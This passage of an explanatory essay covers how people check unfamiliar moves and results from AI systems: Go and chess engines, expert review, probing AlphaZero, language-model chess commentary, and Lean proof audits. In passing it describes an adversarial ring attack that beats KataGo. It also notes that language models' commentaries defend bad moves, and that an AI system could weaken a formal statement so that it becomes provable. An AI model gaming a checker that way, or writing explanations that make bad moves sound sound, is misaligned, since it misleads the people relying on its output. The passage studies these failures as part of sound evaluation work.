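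With rotation excluded, the six models ranked in almost the same order by consistency as by agreement with Stockfish, and only the top two swapped places. Consistency may therefore be a rough guide to accuracy, though six models are too few to be sure. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo had the smallest average gap on reflected boards, but it left 109 of the 500 pairs unanswered. Comparisons of consistency should therefore count missing answers as well as contradictory ones.

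### What passing and failing show

A consistency violation proves that at least one of the system's answers is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a player finds that an engine recommends a strange move but scores the same move much lower on a mirrored board. The engine may have overrated the move in the original position or underrated it in the mirrored one. To find out which, the player still has to search both positions more deeply or look for a concrete refutation.

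Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A program that rated every chess position a draw would pass all four of the tests given to Leela. An engine that overrates a fortress will probably overrate its mirror image too. Averaging the scores from every orientation of the board would guarantee that they agree, but it wouldn't remove an error they all share.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 strange moves are mistakes, and a mirroring test flags 20 of them. The test also flags 9 of the 900 sound moves, because the engine misjudges the mirrored positions.

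| Result of the test | Moves | Mistakes | Share that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores disagree | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Scores agree | 971 | 80 | 8.2% |

A failed check raises the chance of a mistake from 10% to 69%, while a passed check lowers it only to 8.2%. Several checks help if they expose different errors, but repeating the same kind of check adds little. For the same reason, an adversary's failure to beat a system is limited evidence that the system is sound. KataGo had stopped losing to the original cyclic adversary months before a retrained version beat it.

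### Whether rare failures matter

These weaknesses are largely irrelevant to someone using KataGo to review games. Large rings seldom form unless a player is trying to build one, and Leela's worst inconsistencies appeared in a tiny fraction of positions. The cyclic attack is a poor reason to reject an odd opening move, unless the engine's main line leads to a large ring with few empty points around it.

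Even a low failure rate adds up over many positions, however. In the recommended-move test, 0.03% of positions produced a difference of more than 0.5. At that rate, about one in 40 games of 80 positions would include such a failure, assuming that failures are independent and that the engine searches only 400 positions each time. Longer searches would make these failures rarer, and many of them would not change the engine's choice of move.

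The average rate is also wrong to use when something selects the positions. An opponent who knows about the cyclic attack will steer towards it, as Pelrine did, so a failure that was almost absent from ordinary games can decide nearly every game. The optimizer's curse can have a similar effect without a hostile opponent, and KataGo's mistake about rings had survived years of self-play. The reply is therefore stronger for familiar positions than for a move whose value depends on an unusual position several turns later.

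## Expert review in games

A player who sees a program make a strange move often asks a stronger player about it. The stronger player compares the move with principles that have held up in other games and looks for the opponent's best reply. If an engine is available, the stronger player also checks its evaluation and may change their mind.

### White 20

DeepMind published games that AlphaGo played against itself, with explanations by professional players. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan explains the third game with help from Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. At move 20, White placed a stone directly against a black one in the corner, in such an odd spot that Fan assures readers it is not a misprint.

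The reviewers began with Black's natural replies. If Black defends the corner, White blocks from the outside and extends along the left side. Black gets territory at the top, but one stone is inefficiently placed. If Black blocks on the outside instead, White lives in the corner and still has time to stop Black from making good use of the wall. The reviewers preferred White's position in both cases.

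They checked the first result with tewari, a technique in which a player rearranges the moves that led to a position. The stones end up in the same places, but the new order may consist of exchanges that a professional already knows how to judge. In the new order, White made a common approach to the corner and Black twice answered in the wrong direction. White also made a push that lost a little, but this loss was small compared with Black's.

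Tewari lets experts apply what they know about ordinary moves to an unfamiliar one, so any mistakes in that knowledge carry over. They can also judge only one line at a time with it. In the game, AlphaGo chose a different reply for Black, and Fan needed eight more diagrams to cover the moves up to 28. He and his colleagues expected White 20 to appear in many later games, but they reached no definite conclusion about whether it was good.

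Move 136 took the reviewers even longer. White seemed to be giving away points, and after several hours they thought they had found the reason. Then Zhou noticed a forcing move for Black that would capture three white stones in the line they were relying on. They could not find a way to save the stones, but when they played the position out, they saw that White could use them to gain elsewhere and still do well. If they had stopped when Zhou found the forcing move, they would have judged move 136 a mistake instead of defending it.

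Fan called White 126 a mistake because it lost territory for no clear gain. AlphaGo's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 56% after move 106 to 53% after move 133, so by that estimate White's position did not worsen between those moves. White 126 may have lost points without reducing White's chance of winning.

The reviewers were less reliable about the game as a whole. After about 80 moves, Gu and Zhou called the game "totally one-sided" in White's favour, while AlphaGo gave White only a 51.5% chance of winning. When Fan told them this, they sighed and said that professionals often feel sure of a huge advantage that disappears after a few soft moves. White did win, but AlphaGo had favoured Black for part of the middle game, so the result doesn't show that their confidence was justified.

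All three knew how strong AlphaGo was, so they had a reason to keep looking until its moves made sense. While discussing another move, Fan marvelled that "no matter the move, there is some way to make it work". This is worrying because an expert who can justify any move will also justify bad ones. A stricter test would mix AlphaGo's strange moves with strange moves by weaker players, hide the players' names, and ask the experts which moves were sound.

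### An invasion that experts rejected

Many Go players start a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, where the two fourth lines cross. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and usually live there with a small territory, but the defender builds a wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers long advised against invading early, because a wall is most useful when the board is nearly empty. Go programs invaded early anyway, and in 2017 professionals were struggling to copy them. The invasion has since become an ordinary opening move.

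The old advice against the invasion was reasonable given how people played it. The standard sequence ended with an exchange on the second line, which secured the invader's corner but also strengthened the defender's wall. Programs often left this exchange out and played elsewhere, so the wall kept its weaknesses. Experts had judged the invasion together with its usual follow-up and then rejected the invasion itself. Before rejecting a move on principle, a reviewer should check whether the principle depends on a continuation that the program would not play.

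### The Deep Blue bug

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3.5 points to 2.5. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue was losing when it made a puzzling rook move. It resigned after his reply. According to the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, Kasparov thought Deep Blue had seen a checkmate 20 or more moves away and was trying to delay it. Boyd, of the University of Houston, quotes Silver's claim that Kasparov decided "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". A bug had caused the move, and Silver argues that Kasparov's mistake about it unsettled him for the rest of the match.

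The evidence for the bug is good. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Foo (*Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, 2014) that the computer had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to a random one. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu had already described the bug in his book *Behind Deep Blue* and attributed it to the way the program managed its time. The bug had also made a smaller version of the computer lose a pawn for nothing in a training game, and the team fixed it the night after game one.

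There is much less evidence that the move affected Kasparov. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing it, and he said the effect on later games was his theory and he did not know if it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov thought the idea ridiculous. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) reports that Kasparov says in his own book that he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do in lost positions. He has an obvious reason to play it down, but *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes him as exuberant after the game, and its account of the game does not mention the rook move.

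At least one expert did look for a purpose in the move. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Hyatt at first called the story of a random move nonsense. Another poster recalled that Hyatt had suggested the rook move might be the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have required an extremely deep search. After someone quoted Hsu's book, which Hyatt had proofread years earlier, he accepted that there had been a bug. He still thought the supposed effect on Kasparov was idle speculation.

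Press reports made the story harder to check by treating two different moves as one. Finley's *Wired* article illustrates the bug story with grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for a refined move "of defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing in game one, so Seirawan must have meant a different move, probably one from game two.

Game two is better evidence of how an expert can misjudge a program. Kasparov expected Deep Blue to go after material with its queen, but it played a quiet bishop move instead. He found it so hard to believe a computer had chosen this move that he suggested people might have helped. The move has an ordinary explanation in the computer's log, which Hyatt reproduces. When the search went one level deeper, the queen move's score fell from 55 to 32, and the program switched to the bishop move, which scored 37.

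Later in the same game, Deep Blue made an error that, according to analysis published soon afterwards, would have let Kasparov force a draw by perpetual check. He resigned instead. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have tried for the draw against a person but gave the computer "the benefit of the doubt". Kasparov thus trusted a bad move from the same program whose good move had made him suspect cheating. His team told him about the draw the next day.

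### How much a result should change a verdict

Hsu wrote about the error in game two under the heading "A Bad Move That Wins". Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck or later choices decided the result. If Kasparov had played on and drawn, people would probably remember the move as the blunder that let him save the game. With the other results unchanged, the match would have ended 3–3.

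A game's result is usually weak evidence about any one move. Suppose nine in ten of a program's strange moves are sound, and that it wins 60% of games after a sound move and 50% after a mistake. A win should raise a reviewer's confidence that a particular strange move was sound from 90% to 91.5%, and a loss should lower it to 87.8%. A reviewer who would call the move brilliant after a win and a blunder after a loss is relying far too much on the result. AlphaGo's move 37 has its reputation partly because AlphaGo won the game.

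The result of a game deserves more weight in judging a move when a reviewer can trace the result to that move, for instance because a forced sequence captures the program's stones five turns later. Otherwise, it helps if the reviewer writes down a verdict on the move before the game ends.

### Did professionals get better?

If experts can learn from the strange moves they study, their own play should improve. Shin and colleagues looked for this in professional games from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after its own choice and after the human's. The researchers then calculated a Decision Quality Index:

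$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move})$$

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of its first novel move, so a game whose first novel move is move 10 scores 50.

Decision quality had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after strong programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from precedent sooner in their games. The table shows average decision quality relative to ordinary moves in the earlier period, adjusted for player and move number.

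| | Before strong programs | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as other moves and nearly caught up with them. But only one move per game, or about one in 60, counts as novel, so these moves directly account for only about 3% of the average improvement. Novelty may have mattered more than that, because a new move also changes the positions that follow, but this comparison doesn't measure those effects.

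The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to strong programs, so it cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. But the rise was sudden, which makes slow causes, such as gradually better teaching, less likely. Shin and colleagues say only that programs "may have" led players to explore new moves. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found that professionals' moves improved after the first public release of a strong Go program. Their data covered 750,990 moves from 25,033 games, or 30 moves per game.

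The timing of the gains fits what is known about how professionals trained. Karlsson points out in a popular essay that the gains coincided with the release of Leela Zero, a free program that people could use to analyse their own positions. An official of the Korea Baduk Association told Facebook AI (2019), which made the program ELF OpenGo, that almost every competitive Korean professional was using it to analyse games by early 2019.

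### Learning or memorising

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. The improvement also appeared in moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game has already left the recorded openings, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move. Adding 600,000 program moves to the historical data hardly changed the rise in novelty.

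The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these tests misunderstand how people memorise Go. Chess players memorise whole positions, but Go players learn local sequences, which barely affect one another early on. In one of the writer's own games, the position after move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games, yet through move 36 both players had played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. An opening also often has more than ten almost equally good moves, so an opponent who avoids KataGo's top move may still play something familiar.

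This is a strong objection to the memorisation tests. tuesdaybornwhale goes further and concludes that programs have had little effect on human performance. An earlier study by a related group found no improvement after move 60, and a typical game lasts about 240 moves. tuesdaybornwhale estimates that a player makes only five to ten real decisions in the first 60 moves, and these tend to matter less than later ones.

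The quality index may not be sensitive enough to support that conclusion, for a reason tuesdaybornwhale also gives. On an empty board, increasing White's compensation for moving second by one point, from 6.5 to 7.5, raised White's win rate on tuesdaybornwhale's computer from 44% to 60%. Late in the game, when one side is often far ahead, one point may hardly change the win rate. Professionals could therefore have become better at saving points in the second half of the game without much effect on the index. Scoring late moves in points, using only close games, would be a fairer test.

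Memorised moves can also improve a player's game, since copying a better opening leads to a better position. But they are poor evidence that the player could judge an unfamiliar move, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

### KataGo as both teacher and examiner

In this research, KataGo both picks the best move and scores the human's choice, so anyone who copies it gets 100 whether or not the move is right. Suppose move A really gives a 50% chance of winning and move B gives 51%, but KataGo rates A at 52% and B at 51%. A professional who switches from B to A after studying with KataGo rises from 99 to 100 on the index, while their actual chance of winning falls by one percentage point.

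Leaving out exact matches does not remove the problem, because KataGo still scores the remaining moves and may give higher scores to a style that players have learned from it. Professionals who studied with Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo could also score higher if those programs rate moves similarly to KataGo.

Even so, the circularity is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Go programs are so much stronger than people that their advice should be right far more often than wrong. Lantz includes an estimate that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its games against professionals even when it gives them a two-stone handicap. The circularity is a bigger problem when judging a single unfamiliar move, because KataGo's error may be as large as the difference it is supposed to measure.

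Professionals' results against each other can't show whether they have improved as a group, because one player's win is another's loss. Researchers could instead have today's professionals play a fixed program they had not trained with, at a fixed handicap, and compare the results with earlier players' results against the same program. Those earlier results would have to exist already, because researchers can no longer recruit professionals who have never studied with an engine.

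### What a reviewer can add to an engine

An expert's approval of a move is less independent as evidence than it used to be, because a professional who finds a move natural may have learned it from an engine. tuesdaybornwhale describes having to resist the temptation to stop thinking whenever the engine is on. When two professionals agree with KataGo about an opening, they may mostly be repeating what they learned from it. An opinion written down before anyone looks at the engine is stronger evidence, though it can still reflect years of training with one.

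Experts are still good at suggesting what to test. Zhou suggested a forcing move that overturned an explanation that had taken hours to build, and anyone with an engine could now check such a suggestion in minutes. Experts also know things about the player that an engine's estimate leaves out, such as whether a club player will find the follow-up to an early corner invasion.

Expert reviewers can also draw advice for other positions from a single move, which the engine's numbers don't provide by themselves. A teacher might say that the early corner invasion works better if the invader leaves out the exchange on the second line. An engine can test this advice on a hundred new positions, with and without the exchange. If the teacher also has to say beforehand where the advice should fail, the test will soon show whether the explanation fits only the original game.

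## Explanations drawn from the system

A teacher who explains a program's strange move relies on their own knowledge of the game. Researchers have also tried to draw explanations from the program itself, by studying the numbers inside its network or by having a language model put an engine's analysis into words. These explanations may help people tell good moves from bad ones, or may only make them more willing to accept whatever the program proposes.

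In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 surprising moves were mistakes. Suppose an expert who sees no explanation accepts half of the sound moves and half of the mistakes.

| | Sound moves accepted | Mistakes accepted | Mistakes among accepted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90 of 180 | 10 of 20 | 10% |
| Reassuring explanation | 144 of 180 | 16 of 20 | 10% |
| Informative explanation | 144 of 180 | 4 of 20 | 2.7% |

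Experts accept 160 of the program's moves with the reassuring explanation and 148 with the informative one, so a researcher who only counted accepted moves would prefer the reassuring explanation. A study has to include explanations of bad moves to tell the two apart.

### The case for explanations in experts' terms

Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Domain-Level Explainability*, a position paper with no experiment, that experts need explanations most where nobody can test a strategy. They consider systems that learn by trial and error and might one day advise on competition between companies or on military conflict. They argue that some of these problems are too complex for established planning methods, and that such systems could find strategies beyond those of human experts. But experts will not rely on systems they don't trust, and a representative real-world trial is often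 impossible. Andrulis and colleagues conclude that trust has to come from explanations in the terms of the expert's own field.

Andrulis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can explain strategies that are better than a person's. One common method approximates a network with a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, but the simpler model would probably lose whatever made the strategy better. Many methods also assume that the expert already knows the right action and only needs to see how the system reached it. They ask instead for projections of what will happen next, answers to "what if" questions, an account of the risks, and a warning when the situation is unlike those the system learned from.

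The premise that these systems can outdo experts is based on results in games. Andrulis and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 and OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2. One of them said that players now copy its style. But both programs learned from huge numbers of games with a clear winner. When nobody can test a strategy, a system also has little to learn from, so success in games is weak evidence that its advice on such strategies will be good.

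The step from trust to explanation is even weaker. Experts may refuse to use a system they don't understand, but that doesn't mean they should use one whose explanation satisfies them. The four requests are more useful than the argument for them, because people can check some of the answers. If a system recommends a price cut and predicts that a rival will match it within a month, people who know the rival can judge whether that is likely. But the same system produced both the recommendation and the prediction, so both may rest on the same mistake.

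### Looking for human ideas in AlphaZero

A neural network processes a position in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess ideas in AlphaZero's activations in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). AlphaZero was trained without human games, so any such ideas must have developed in self-play.

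Their method is called concept probing. A concept here is any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took many concepts from the evaluation code of an old version of Stockfish and wrote 116 more. For each concept and layer, they fitted a probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that predicts the concept's value:

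$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(w \cdot z_i + b - c_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here $z_i$ is the layer's activations in position $i$, $c_i$ is the concept's value there, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted. The last term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. Fitting a probe does not change AlphaZero. If the probe predicts the concept well in new positions, the layer contains information about it. The researchers also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network, to check that training had made the concept easier to predict.

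Probes could predict many human concepts well, usually by about layer 10 of 20. AlphaZero's evaluations also implied piece values close to those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games by versions from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He too found that AlphaZero learned the value of pieces first and king safety later, which is good support for the probe results.

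However, a probe can find information that the network does not use. Probes recovered information about "imbalance", a Stockfish score for unequal combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last layer before its move and value calculations separate. Imbalance also played almost no part in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations. Most of the patterns the researchers found in later layers remain unexplained, which is a serious gap for anyone judging an unfamiliar move, since those layers are closest to the choice of move.

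Even a complete explanation of why AlphaZero chose a move might reveal little about how good the move is. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the probabilities each version gave to Black's third moves in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, before searching ahead. Two versions gave about 90% to a knight move, and the other two gave more than 85% to a pawn move. Many players consider the moves equally good, so an accurate explanation of why one version strongly favors the knight move would not show that the knight move is better.

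### Extracting ideas people may not have

Probing finds only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for new concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They published a revised version in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

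They represented a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a list of weights $v$ with one weight per activation. The weighted sum $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations $z$. They found each direction in three steps.

1. They generated 1,308 AlphaZero games and kept 3,974 positions where the final network preferred a different move from a slightly weaker, earlier version. These positions should involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late.
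2. They ran a tree search from each position and recorded the line AlphaZero preferred, along with lines it had clearly rated lower or explored less.
3. They looked for the smallest set of weights that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every move:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

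$z_t^{+}$ denotes the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ denotes the activations at the same point in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. $T$ is the length of the lines and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest branching point. The formula minimises the sum of the weights' sizes, which favours directions that use few activations. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. The published formula also allows a useless solution with every weight at zero, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.

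Suppose a layer has only three activations and the minimum difference is 1. After one move, the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (0, 2, −3), and after two moves by (1, 2, 1). A weight of −⅓ on the third activation would meet the minimum after one move but not after two. The smallest weights that meet it both times are (0, 0.5, 0), so the concept is whatever the second activation measures. Schut and colleagues searched layers with 16,384 activations each.

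The method produces many directions, including familiar ideas and some that fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they collected example positions and looked for a "student" that didn't already know it, meaning an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of those positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then trained each student to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

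A novelty filter then compared each remaining direction with activations from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games. The researchers tried to rebuild the direction from the main patterns in each set and calculated

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

The researchers kept a concept only if this value was positive no matter how many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

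Neither filter tests whether the concept leads to good moves. A student passes by agreeing with AlphaZero, so a mistaken habit that is absent from human games could be both teachable and novel. Schut and colleagues did reject puzzle positions where AlphaZero's estimate disagreed with its results in self-play or changed sharply along the line. This is useful evidence of soundness, but it depends on AlphaZero. They also removed positions that tablebases had solved, because these were too trivial for grandmasters. That was reasonable for teaching, but it left no puzzles with an independent exact answer.

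### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants, who were thanked by name in the preprint, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose moves without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no names or descriptions of the concepts. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player was given 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting the repeated ones. The players are not identified in the results.

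| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The journal version gives the counts. It lists 7 of 15 (47%) for the fourth grandmaster, while the preprint's 44% corresponds to 7 of 16. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51.

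The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and the usual calculation across concepts with these rises and falls gives at least about 0.3. The gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the results for all 13 concepts came from only four people.

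Neither version of the paper describes a control group. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the second phase may have taught the grandmasters to look for odd, slow moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but think that grandmasters already look for such moves. They could have tested each grandmaster on concepts that only another grandmaster had studied. If scores had risen equally on those, studying the specific concepts would not explain the improvement.

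Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move and the player's notes did not give wrong reasoning for it. They did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives. In one endgame, AlphaZero played a pawn move that forced a draw. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", arguing that a queen move carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. If the queen move also holds the draw, it was the better practical choice, but a player who chose it would have scored zero.

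The study therefore shows more directly that people can learn to predict AlphaZero's ideas than that those ideas are sound. Most of the ideas are probably sound, given AlphaZero's strength, but researchers could check by having a different engine score all the grandmasters' moves in new positions, or by having taught and untaught players finish the games.

One puzzle does contain an explanation that helps people judge the move. White can develop a bishop to e3 at once, as the grandmaster did, or first attack a knight from g5, as AlphaZero did. Black's natural reply to the attack is to push a pawn to h6, after which the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. According to Schut and colleagues, White is then better with the pawn on h6 and lost without it. Anyone can check this by putting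 the pawn back on its original square and evaluating the position with another engine. Explanations like this would help meet Andrulis and colleagues' request for answers to "what if" questions.

Most of the concepts have no such simple description. Schut and colleagues described them in words as best they could and drew a graph linking each to human concepts such as space or king safety. The graph contains 29% of all possible links, so someone looking for a plausible human interpretation of a concept will usually find one.

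### Language models as commentators

Engines evaluate positions accurately without giving reasons, and the fluent explanations that language models write are often based on a misreading of the board. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often these explanations are wrong. They asked six language models to explain one move in each of 325 positions for an intermediate player. The positions came from a textbook, recent tournament games and a set of deliberately difficult cases.

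The ACT-Eval checking method splits each commentary into claims and then into sub-claims, and counts a claim as false if any of its sub-claims is false. In one example, a commentary describes a queen move as centralising the queen, attacking a bishop and preparing to enter along an open file. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, uses more than 15 chess tools to look up pieces, list attacks, play out moves and consult Stockfish. These checks show that the queen is now in the centre but doesn't attack the bishop, and that a pawn blocks the file.

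Four of the models also wrote commentaries with access to these tools. The table gives their results without tools and then with them.

| Model | Wrong sub-claims | Expert ideas covered | Score for spotting bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% to 9.2% | 44.6% to 44.0% | 12.5 to 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% to 13.4% | 45.3% to 58.3% | 22.2 to 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% to 7.5% | 58.2% to 60.9% | 22.2 to 50.0 |
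| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% to 14.4% | 30.1% to 57.2% | 23.3 to 64.3 |

The last column combines the share of moves a model called bad that were bad with the share of bad moves it caught. Of 265 clearly good or clearly bad moves, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, but its score implies that only five of them were. Picking 39 moves at random would catch about six. Its commentary therefore failed to criticise 36 of the 41 bad moves, much like the reassuring explanation in the first table. Asking the models to explain a move may have encouraged them to defend it.

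With tools, GPT-5.4 caught all 41 bad moves and wrongly criticised only two others. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this mainly shows that a model can use an engine's evaluation. Because GPT-5.4's verdict follows Stockfish's score, a player who reads both has only one piece of evidence about the move's quality. The commentary can still help by pointing out a threat or a weak square that the player can check.

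Even with tools, about 41% of GPT-5.4's complete claims contained at least one error, usually about whether a tactical idea works. The true error rates may be higher, because the judge also misses mistakes. Of the 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked wrong, it missed 21% with tools and 48% without them. An older method, which asks a language model for an overall rating, also did badly. Of 264 commentaries in which at least half the sub-claims were wrong, it rated 39.8% as highly relevant.

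The share of an expert's ideas that a commentary covers is a poor measure of how well it explains an unfamiliar move. Hebbar and colleagues took the expected ideas from one expert source per position, so a commentator who found a different but correct reason would get no credit. Newer models have replaced the six in the study and may make fewer errors, but they would need the same kind of test, with bad moves included.

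### Whether the explanation matches the computation

A true statement about the board may have nothing to do with why an engine chose its move. A language model that explains a Stockfish move is given the engine's scores and lines but not what happens inside its network, so the reasons it gives are an interpretation, much like a human commentator's. ACT-Eval tests whether those reasons are true of the position, not whether Stockfish's calculation depended on them.

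Researchers can test for such dependence by changing the activations. Schut and colleagues took directions for known human strategic themes, strengthened each one inside AlphaZero's network and gave the network puzzles on that theme. It solved more of them, and the improvement was larger for directions that had identified their theme more accurately. This is much better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the directions influence the network's choice. But the test covered only human themes and used the network without its search. To test an explanation of one unfamiliar move, a researcher could weaken the proposed concept in that position and see whether AlphaZero still plays the move, then repeat the test with random directions for comparison.

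Explanations in human terms may miss much of what matters in a network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes recognised concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by the 15th of 18 layers. They conclude that the network's representations become less human as it gets closer to choosing a move. The later layers might instead hold the same concepts in a form that simple probes cannot detect.

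They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Accuracy on knight outposts, for example, fell from 84% to 72%. They attribute the drop to the network having memorised common patterns, but it may be partly due to the probes, which had learned from standard positions. Either way, an explanation that works in ordinary positions may be less reliable in unusual ones, where people most need it.

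An explanation can help someone judge a move even if it doesn't match the program's computation. The point about the pawn on h6 would be a good reason for the bishop's detour even if AlphaZero had chosen it for some other reason. An explanation that matches the program's computation is more useful for predicting where the program will fail. If researchers had found that KataGo judged large rings of stones by their local shape, they could have looked for rings that this rule gets wrong before an adversary found them.

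## Proofs, simulators and experiments outside games

Anyone with the right tools can check the steps of an unfamiliar proof from an AI system without knowing how the system found it. Other fields have weaker tests. A simulator may model the world inaccurately, a quick measurement may be a poor stand-in for the result people care about, and experts may have to judge a research idea from a written plan alone.

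### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. As with a tablebase, it doesn't matter how strange the steps look. But while a tablebase has the rules of chess built in, somebody has to translate each theorem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is right.

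For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many numbers p for which p and p + 2 are both prime. If the translator writes "or" instead of "and", the statement follows easily from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean will accept the proof, and a careless reader may think that someone has proved the conjecture.

Authors can also leave gaps by writing the Lean keyword "sorry" in place of a proof or by adding their own axioms. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), which introduces an auditing tool called LeanTrail, warns that a project can compile even though its main theorem depends on a gap several steps back. LeanTrail finds such gaps mechanically and uses a language model only to judge whether the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. The model may get this wrong, but it cannot make an unproved theorem count as proved.

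Running several independently written proof checkers reduces the risk that a bug in one lets a wrong proof through. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the 1979 conjecture that some easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed three such checkers, but that no published expert review of the whole proof was known.

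People can reduce errors in translating informal statements into formal ones by agreeing on the formal version first. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project in which two reviewers other than the author must approve each formal statement before anyone writes its proof. This stops an AI system from weakening a statement to make it provable. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, has an AI system compare each formal statement with the informal one, but its policy states that this is not expert review.

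### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof.

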